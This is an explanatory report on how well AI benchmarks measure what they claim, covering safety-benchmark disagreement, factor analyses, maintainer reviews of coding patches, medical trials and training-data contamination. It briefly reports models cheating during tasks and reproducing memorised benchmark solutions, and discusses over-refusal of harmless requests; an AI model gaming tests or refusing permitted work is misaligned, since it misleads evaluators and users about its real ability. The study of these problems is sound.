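| **Reasoning, written** | | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Bias, multiple choice** | | | 0.1 |

If the tests measured what their names suggest, the two reasoning tests would agree closely, and so would the two bias tests. Here those correlations are only 0.3 and 0.1. The high ones, 0.9 and 0.8, belong to pairs that share a format, so these tests mostly show which models are good at multiple choice and which write answers that the grader likes. (With only five models, correlations this size can also arise by chance, and a real study needs many more.)

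### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Desai and colleagues ran this kind of check on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. Benchmark papers describe their subjects inconsistently, so the team first gave similar benchmarks a common label, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal (declining harmful requests). They then dropped four benchmarks on which the better models' scores were too similar and four, including bAbI, on which the ranking depended on following format instructions, which left 48.

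Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. The average correlation was 0.29 lower for safety benchmarks than for capability benchmarks, and many pairs of tests for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe text had correlations around zero or below. A model's rank on one bias test could therefore be nearly useless for predicting its rank on another.

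The team checked this on individual questions by testing whether a single ability level for each model predicted its right and wrong answers on two benchmarks as well as a separate level for each benchmark did. They measured the probability that the predictions ranked a random right answer above a random wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. Among benchmarks that shared a label, separate levels raised this probability by only 0.012 for capability benchmarks but by 0.032 for safety benchmarks.

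The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because they correlated with one another whatever their labels. With summarisation excluded, two benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly on average than two with different labels. A "reasoning" test therefore predicted a model's rank on "knowledge" tests as well as it predicted its rank on other reasoning tests. The set-up may have contributed. Desai and colleagues allowed only about five tokens (short pieces of text) for a multiple-choice answer, which leaves most models no room to write out their working, and a reasoning test without working is closer to a test of recall.

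Format had a large influence on the correlations between scores. Racial-bias and gender-bias scores from the same benchmark correlated much more strongly than gender-bias scores from two different benchmarks, with a gap of 0.72 between the average correlations. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, the team also estimated how much a shared construct and a shared scoring format contributed to the correlation between two benchmarks. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for construct. When the team only distinguished tests graded by an AI model from all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the construct coefficient fell to about zero.

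Those coefficients need caution because nearly all the refusal tests used an AI grader and none of the reasoning tests did, so it is hard to separate the effect of the ability tested from that of the test format. The benchmark SG-Bench provides clearer evidence because it tests refusal in two ways. Its multiple-choice version gave rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of the refusal tests with written answers.

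BBQ is a widely used test of social bias. One question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the text gives no way to know. A model with a stereotyped view of men might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons carelessly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. The difference in average absolute correlation was 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. Yet Desai and colleagues found that BBQ was the only bias benchmark in the release documents for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

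People who ask such questions still benefit from a model with a higher BBQ score, because a model careful enough not to assume John is strong does less harm than a careless one. But the score is poor evidence that the model would treat Maria and John equally when ranking job applications, where "not enough information" is seldom an option.

The method does not classify every safety test as a capability test. OR-Bench, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, agreed far more with other tests of over-refusal than with any group of capability tests. The results were also similar for older and newer models. When Desai and colleagues split the models at October 2024, eight of their nine main results held in both groups, and the ninth pointed the same way, but there were too few models to be sure. The gap in agreement between capability and safety benchmarks was wider among the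 newer models, although the study included few of the strongest systems of 2026.

### When low agreement is no fault

Weak correlations do not necessarily mean that a test is bad. Doctors and midwives give newborn babies an Apgar score, which adds up marks for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and colour. The total is useful even if the five signs do not rise and fall together, because each one matters to the baby's health. Desai and colleagues use this example, and they do not treat disagreement among safety benchmarks as proof of poor construction. "Safety" may refer to several different properties, and the right answer to a borderline request can depend on who is asking and where.

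Refusal is the clearest case. Models that did better at declining harmful requests tended to do worse at answering harmless ones, with an average correlation of −0.42. Both kinds of test can be valid, and a developer needs both because a model that refuses everything would get full marks on the harmful requests.

This reply defends the tests but not the usual way of reporting them. If bias has many sides, a single score covers only one, and a company that publishes that score under the heading "bias" claims too much. Whichever explanation is right, a buyer cannot infer from one good result that the model would do well on a different test with the same name.

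### One general ability or several

The strong agreement among capability tests raises a harder question, which is whether they measure several abilities that usually go together or a single one. Psychologists approach it with factor analysis, a method that explains many correlated scores by a few hidden quantities called factors. For a single factor, the model is

score = loading × factor + error,

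where the loading gives the strength of the connection between the test and the factor. On a standard scale, the correlation between any two tests should then equal the product of their loadings. Suppose three tests have correlations of 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. Loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 reproduce all of them (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and so on), so one factor is enough. Now add a fourth test with a loading of 0.6. It should correlate with the third at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the true figure is 0.70, those two tests have something in common that the general factor misses, and the analyst may add a second factor to account for it.

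Whether to add a second factor is partly a matter of taste. Earlier studies of language models variously found one dominant factor, three factors and eight, and the number depended on the rule for when to stop adding factors as well as on the data.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of task from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, such as spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. An ordinary factor analysis gave one factor that accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Models with more parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) tended to score higher on this factor, and model size accounted for about 47% of the variation in it. Kearns concluded that the "general ability" earlier researchers had reported was mostly a stand-in for size.

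He then built a model in which size influences several abilities, and these influence the scores along an S-shaped curve that allows for guessing. This model had three large factors instead of one dominant one, and they accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. They corresponded roughly to simple counting and parsing, to common sense and humour, and to multi-step reasoning.

The evidence that size explains the general factor is weaker than this suggests. Kearns also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve but without size, and it split the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. Correcting for the shape of the scores therefore seems to have broken up the general factor, and adding size changed little. His full model predicted scores on tasks he had held back somewhat better than an existing method, with lower errors on 12 of 19 tasks, but the difference could easily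 be due to chance.

A factor that rises with model size can still be a real ability. If every pupil in a school, from age 6 to age 16, takes tests in mathematics, French and geography, one factor will dominate the scores because older pupils do better at everything. Age explains much of that factor, but the older pupils really do know more. The factor cannot show whether mathematics and French are separate talents among the 11-year-olds. To find that out, the school would have to compare pupils of the same age.

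Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did a similar analysis of recent models, using a leaderboard from July 2026. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models, so he adjusted for release date instead. He asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or have models carry out tasks with software, measure anything that academic tests don't. Only 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and some of these were the same model at different effort settings.

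Zhu specified two tests before the analysis. The structural test checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own, and they did not. When Zhu extracted three factors, the largest accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half the variation in that factor. Adjusting every score for release date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range included no decrease. The standard rule for choosing the number of factors, which compares the data with random numbers, kept only one before and after the adjustment.

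The predictive test estimated each economic benchmark from the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation. Using three factors instead raised this to 81%, and the improvement was too consistent to put down to chance. So the benchmarks contain more than one dimension of information, although the extra dimensions were too weak for the structural rule to detect with 96 cases.

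These results conflict less than they seem to. The structural rule requires a second factor to stand out from random noise, while the predictive test counts any small gain that keeps recurring. The gain also doesn't show that economic work is a separate ability, because three factors improved predictions for most of the eight other benchmarks as well. The gain disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though these fitted the data worse overall. Three economic benchmarks were always among the eleven predictors, so nobody yet knows how well academic tests alone would predict.

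Zhu recommends that anyone who proposes a new benchmark run both tests and report which it passed. This should take the makers of a "reasoning" or "office work" benchmark little work, since the scores they need are already public. A benchmark that fails both tests is probably measuring general progress rather than the ability it is named for.

### Putting every model on one scale

If one factor explains most of the differences between models, it is natural to report that factor as a single number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed a way to do so even when models have taken different tests. Each model gets an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, on the same scale. In the simplest model of this kind, the expected score is

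1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

Suppose model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one. If the easy benchmark has difficulty 0, A's ability must be about 1 and the hard benchmark's difficulty about 2. Model B took only the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its ability is also about 2. The formula then predicts that B would score 88% on the easy benchmark. A chain of such overlaps can connect models that are years apart, even when the newer ones get everything right on the older tests.

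The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, calculated from 41 benchmarks. It justifies using a single scale on the grounds that benchmark results tend to agree. Across 17 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. Epoch AI acknowledges that part of this agreement comes from mixing old and new models, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

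The index is therefore most useful for long-run comparisons and least useful for the choice most buyers face, between models released within a few weeks of each other. If the easy benchmark in the example tests general knowledge and the hard one tests programming, B may be specialized in programming, and the prediction of 88% could be far too high. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked at what remains after removing the general factor, and described a profile of strengths and weaknesses named after Anthropic's Claude models. Two models with the same index can differ a good deal along that dimension.

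The spacing of the scale is a separate problem. Ho and colleagues found that estimated ability has grown at a steady rate, although their method uses no dates. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that benchmark data may only rank models, showing that one is better than another but not how much better. In the formula above, the distances between models come from the assumed shape of the curve. Another curve that kept the same order could turn steady growth into a speed-up or a slowdown, so a claim that progress has accelerated needs support from a measure with natural units, such as the hours of human work that a model can save.

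The index is still useful. Zhu's 77% is a lot for a plain average to explain, and someone who wants to know roughly where a model stands will learn more from the index than from any single benchmark. Zhu recommends publishing the separate scores beside it.

### Whose concerns a benchmark covers

A benchmark can pass every statistical check described so far and still leave out things that matter to the people a model will affect. Correlations show whether tests agree, but tests can agree because their creators all had the same interests. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that popular benchmarks not only measure AI systems but also influence what developers build and what the public thinks the systems are good at. Whoever writes the questions therefore has a say in both.

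A review of 20 question-answering benchmarks found that several had too many questions about men and about Western places. Elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. This kind of imbalance can change a ranking. Suppose 80% of the questions in a test of world knowledge concern Western countries. One model gets 95% of those right and 50% of the rest, for a total of 86%. Another gets 85% of both and comes second. If half the questions concerned the rest of the world, the second model would lead by 85% to 72.5%. The published ranking would be in the wrong order for a user in Nairobi or Jakarta, even if every answer were labelled correctly.

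Public benchmarks also omit whole subjects. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities and tendencies that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Of the questions relevant to the regulation, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to make things up and 31.2% its reliability. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replicating or developing AI without human help, which are central to the fear of losing control of AI.

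Branford and Kraft go further and call many benchmarks largely useless, based partly on Bean and colleagues' review. That doesn't follow, because a missing argument for validity is not evidence of invalidity, and GSM8K turned out to be a reasonable test of what it contains. Branford and Kraft's point about definitions is stronger. An engineer may want "mathematical ability" to mean getting the right figures in a particular application, while a cognitive scientist wants to know whether a model solves problems the way people do. A test that suits one may be useless to the other, so its creators have to state its purpose before anyone can judge whether it works.

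The makers of a composite index also choose which abilities to measure, even if they write no questions themselves. If they add ten programming benchmarks and none on nursing or farming, their measure of "general capability" shifts towards programming, and a factor analysis of those scores would not show that nursing and farming were missing.

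## How well scores predict results outside the test

A company choosing a model to process insurance claims wants to know how many claims the model will settle correctly. For this company, a benchmark's criterion validity is how well its scores predict that number. The usual check is to collect scores and outcomes for many systems and measure how strongly the two correlate.

Even a strong correlation may be of little use to a buyer, because buyers mostly consider the best models. Universities have the same problem. They admit applicants with high marks, so marks vary little among their students and explain little of the difference in later results. If r is the correlation across everyone, and u is the spread of marks in the selected group divided by the spread across everyone, the correlation within the selected group is about

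ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²).

Suppose benchmark scores and correctly settled claims have a correlation of 0.8 across all the models of the past three years. If the leading models' scores are only 30% as spread out, the correlation among those models is about 0.37. (The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with the same scatter everywhere.)

Developers also need to know whether changing a model to raise its score will improve the outcome. A correlation between scores and outcomes across existing models can't settle that. For example, pupils with large vocabularies tend to understand what they read, partly because they have read a lot. If a teacher drills a pupil on the 50 words in a vocabulary test, the pupil's mark will go up, but the pupil won't have done the extra reading that helps with comprehension.

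### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. A trial that waits for patients to have strokes or die is slow and needs thousands of people, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a good surrogate. Let T be the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment a patient receives. The surrogate must help to predict the outcome, and it must also satisfy

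P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

One test of a surrogate measurement in medicine is that once a doctor knows it, knowing which treatment the patient had adds nothing to the prediction of the outcome. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to show up in the surrogate. Blood pressure fails this test for a drug that lowers it but also damages the liver, because a patient who takes the drug faces a different risk from an untreated patient with the same blood pressure.

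The best-known failure involved heart drugs. By the 1980s, cardiologists knew that heart attack survivors who had frequent extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them hoping to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did save lives. Doctors first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, and the trial then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo.

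The organisers stopped the trial of two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking them had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). Extra beats predicted death in untreated patients, so if Prentice's condition had held, the group with fewer extra beats would have had fewer deaths. The drugs probably caused dangerous heart rhythms that a count of extra beats did not capture.

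Few surrogates meet Prentice's criterion exactly, and checking it requires the long trial that the surrogate was supposed to replace. Statisticians later developed a more practical check, which compares many trials to see whether the treatments that improved the surrogate most also improved the outcome most. Blood pressure does well on this check, since drugs that lower it in different ways tend to prevent strokes.

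The equivalent for AI would be to make many different changes to a model and check whether the changes that raised its score most also helped its users most. Most evidence only compares a model's score with some result closer to real use.

### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Coding benchmark scores can be compared with the decisions of open-source maintainers, who choose which changes to merge into a project's code. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI audited, uses software tests in place of the maintainers' judgement. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark runs two sets of tests on a model's patch (its proposed change to the code). One set fails until the problem is fixed, and the other passed before the patch and should still pass after it.

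In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept patches that pass these tests. It paid four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 patches written by five models. The maintainers did not know which patches came from AI and which from people.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. They rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably close calls. To allow for these rejections, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose a model attempts 100 problems, 60 of its patches pass the tests and the maintainers accept 30 of those. Its adjusted rate is 30% divided by 0.68, or 44%, and the gap between the tests and the maintainers shrinks from 30 percentage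 points to 16.

The gap was 34.9 points before adjustment and averaged 24.2 points after it. METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The size of the adjustment is uncertain. The 68% human baseline comes from 47 patches, so it has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, which METR's confidence intervals leave out. The example model's adjusted rate would be 55% if the baseline were 55%, and 37% if it were 81%. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points in one to 43 in another. Tests also rejected working code in a few cases, but METR found this on only one of the 27 problems it checked.

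The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch:

- **Code quality:** the code was long-winded or ignored the project's standards.
- **Damage elsewhere:** the patch fixed the problem but broke other code.
- **Core functionality:** the patch did not properly fix the problem, even though it had passed the tests.

Patches can improve while their acceptance rate stays almost the same. Maintainers accepted Claude 4 Opus's patches barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. But on many problems where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the tests, Claude 4 Opus passed them, and maintainers rejected its patches only for code quality.

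METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to complete tasks that the model is expected to succeed at half the time.

| Model | Time horizon judged by tests | Time horizon judged by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
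| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The same model is at the top of both columns, so a buyer could have used the test results to pick the best of the five. But GPT-5 ranks second on the tests and ties for last in the maintainers' judgments. The maintainers found its code quality much weaker than that of Anthropic's models. These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

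The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the test score.

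METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments on it. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, so the 24-point gap can't be assumed to hold for current models. The maintainers worked without the automatic checks that their projects normally run.

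The gap helps explain why experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI in a METR trial from early 2025, even though the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

### Medical advice that doesn't reach the patient

A model can also give a good answer that doesn't help its user. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark papers.) Each participant received one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from caring for themselves to calling an ambulance.

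Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each, and four others listed the relevant conditions. Three groups of participants consulted a language model. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best action in 56.3%. People who consulted the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and significantly worse at naming a condition.

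| Cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's side of the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Part of the loss came from what people told the model. Bean, Payne and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that the participant's first message left out important information in 16 of them. In seven of those, the participant supplied more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and a model told one of them to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

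The rest of the loss came after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Under most benchmarks' rules, an answer that mentions the right condition alongside a wrong one is correct, but the user still has to work out which is right.

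Across models and scenarios, the models' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with their users' results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

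Some features of the trial may exaggerate the problem. Participants acted out an illness for £2.25, and a person who really had the headache might describe it more fully. The scoring also favours longer lists, because an answer counts as correct if it includes any relevant condition. Neither point explains why people with a model did worse at naming conditions than people without one, since both groups had the same task and scoring.

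The age of the models is a bigger reason for caution, because the trial ran from August to October 2024 and all three are now far behind the best. Bean, Payne and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether their users would benefit. A model that asks about missing symptoms, as a doctor would, could prevent much of the first loss. It would also have to explain which of its suggestions matter most.

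### From simulated cases to hospital patients

Microsoft has tested MAI-DxO, a system that works through a simulated case by asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis. In October 2026, the company announced the results in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), alongside a paper in *Science*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

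The benchmark had the system order tests, which is closer to medical practice than an exam question that gives all the relevant facts at once. It also estimated the cost of those tests, so the researchers could see whether the system was getting its diagnoses by ordering everything. A cheaper version still scored 81% on the difficult cases. But Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians, whereas a hospital would often send such patients to specialists, and a correct diagnosis in a simulation doesn't show that a patient would recover sooner.

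Simulated patients can also do better than real people. Bean, Payne and colleagues repeated their trial with a language model playing each participant. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones, and how well they named conditions in a given scenario did not predict how well real people would. Microsoft's results may hold up better outside the test because it simulated case files for a diagnostic system to investigate, rather than members of the public asking for advice. It plans a study with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's assessments with physicians'.

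An earlier study at the same hospital gives some reason for optimism. In it, OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on established diagnostic benchmarks, and the researchers then tested it on the records of real emergency patients. eWeek's *OpenAI's o1 Shows Promise in Diagnosing Real Emergency Room Cases* reports that they did not clean up the records first, so the model had to work with incomplete and disorganised information. Using only what the hospital knew when a patient arrived, o1 gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026).

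Here the benchmarks correctly predicted that o1 would keep its advantage when tested on real records instead of tidy cases. The advantage was smaller later in the patients' visits, at 2% to 10% according to R&D World. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes that the model worked from text alone, without seeing or hearing the patient. The comparison therefore left out information that doctors normally use, and the researchers called for trials in which doctors and AI treat patients as they arrive.

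Google had a chatbot take medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. This is encouraging, but 98 conversations are too few to rule out rare dangers. If 3% of conversations were dangerous enough to stop, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 98. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off than with an ordinary interview.

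### Right once and right every time

A benchmark score is usually an average over single attempts, but many uses depend on whether at least one of several attempts succeeds, or whether all of them do. For example, a programmer who can easily test each answer needs only one to work, while a company that lets a model process invoices unattended needs it to be right every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured both. Its benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

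If a model gets c of its six answers to a question right, its single-try score is c/6. The chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all right is

C(c, 4)/C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Multiplying this chance across the four questions in a family gives the family's consistency score. Suppose a model answers three of the questions correctly all six times and the fourth five times out of six. Its average single-try score for the family is 96%. Its consistency score is C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or only 33%.

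| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The first two models are almost level on single tries but more than five points apart on consistency. The gap has to widen somewhat when one mistake in 16 tries counts as a failure, but how much depends on how the mistakes are spread across questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It does much better because its errors are concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Asking again won't help with those questions, but a user can learn to avoid them. Random errors are harder to anticipate, though a majority vote over several attempts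 would remove many of them.

Visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A buyer who wants a model to read delivery labels would learn little about that ability from its progress in mathematics.

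The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these figures are not failure rates for everyday use. They also don't show that people are more reliable. Individual volunteers, working without a calculator or other aids, answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. This is below every model's single-try score in the table, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three of four volunteers could solve. The researchers did not ask volunteers to answer four versions of a question four times each, but if the volunteers' errors were independent, they would get all 16 right only about a fifth of the time.

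### When better models did improve people's work

Other studies have measured the work that people produce with a model's help. In 2024 the economist Ali Merali paid 300 professional translators to complete translation tasks with access to one of 13 language models or to none. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the translators finished 12.3% faster, their work received higher grades, and they earned 16.1% more per minute, including bonuses for quality.

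Merali repeated the exercise in 2025 with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in the models cut the time their tasks took by about 8%. The gains were larger for analysis and writing than for tasks in which the model had to use other software.

Neither experiment measured models by their benchmark scores, but models with more training compute generally scored higher at the time, so a buyer who chose by score would usually have picked a more helpful model. The design also comes closer to the medical check on surrogates than a correlation between scores and sales would. Workers were assigned to models at random, so the differences in speed can't be due to better workers choosing better models. The 13 models had mostly improved through more computing power and better training methods, which can raise both a benchmark score and a translator's output. Training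 on questions that resemble the benchmark's is a different way to raise the score, and the experiments did not test it.

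## How scores rise without the ability rising

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on questions like those in the benchmark, by testing many versions and publishing the best result, or by making the test conditions more favourable. Some models also cheat during a task.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, which includes many benchmarks, their answers and discussions of both. They usually try to remove documents that share long runs of words with a test question, but this can miss translated or reworded copies. Coding tasks are especially hard to keep out. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) points out that all 500 tasks in the benchmark come from twelve public projects. Half date from 2020 or earlier, and public training datasets include the kind of discussions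 and fixes the tasks are drawn from.

Outsiders can rarely search a company's training data, so they look for indirect signs of contamination. One method is to write new questions that closely match the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems without AI, matching the originals in number of steps and size of answers.

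The team checked whether the new problems were harder, since that could explain a drop in scores. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Given 15 minutes, people solved about 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

Some newer models scored lower on the new problems than on the old ones, by as much as 8%, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. Models that assigned higher probability to the wording of the old problems tended to have larger gaps (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests that they had memorised some of it. But the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. With about 1,200 problems in each set, a gap of up to three points could also be due to chance.

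The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have been able to solve the problems without having seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. If they are right, contamination doesn't always inflate a score. Even Phi-2, a small model that lost 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

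Another method compares a model's scores on questions written before and after its training data ended. The model can't have memorised the later questions, so a sharp fall in its score on them suggests contamination. In 2024 Naman Jain and colleagues found such a fall for a DeepSeek coding model on programming-contest problems, while the scores of OpenAI's GPT models held steady. The later questions may also differ in difficulty. Brand and Denain mention a test on a relative of SWE-bench in which a model did better on tasks from after its cutoff, though the sample was small and the tasks may have been easier. This method no longer works for SWE-bench Verified, because all of its tasks were written before current models' training data ended.

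### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

A tester can also ask a model for details that it could not have worked out. This method was central to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems and keep the 500 that seemed sound.

The faulty tests that remained helped expose the contamination, because a model that meets an unstated requirement may be reproducing a solution from its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a setting called "edit_only" that was not in the task description. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of the score, slightly more than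 the best published score's rise over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

OpenAI then tested models from different companies for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the description, solution and tests for each task, and up to 15 turns to get the details from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced specifics of some tasks. Given only a task's identification code, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the problem and the exact change that fixed it.

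The example from Claude is weaker. Claude quoted a programmer's comment word for word, but the fix deleted that comment, so Claude could have learned it from the old public code. The benchmark supplies that code during the test anyway, so remembering it would help little.

OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but did not estimate how many points this added. Its evidence is a good reason to ignore a lead of a few points on SWE-bench Verified, but it doesn't show that models got most of their 80% score from memory. OpenAI switched to SWE-Bench Pro because contamination there seemed rarer and milder, but later audited that benchmark and withdrew its support.

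### Publishing the best of many scores

Suppose a developer has N variants of a model, all equally good. Each one's measured score is its true level plus a random error, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The chance that every variant scores less than x standard errors above the true level is

Φ(x)^N,

where Φ(x) is the chance that a single variant does. For x = 2, Φ is 0.977. With 27 variants the chance is 0.977²⁷, or about 54%, so there is a 46% chance that at least one variant scores two standard errors or more too high. A single variant has only a 2.3% chance of doing so. Averaging over all possible results gives the expected error of the best score:

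| Variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site calculates ratings from these votes. The study found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before it released Llama 4, and that developers could keep the results of such tests to themselves. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

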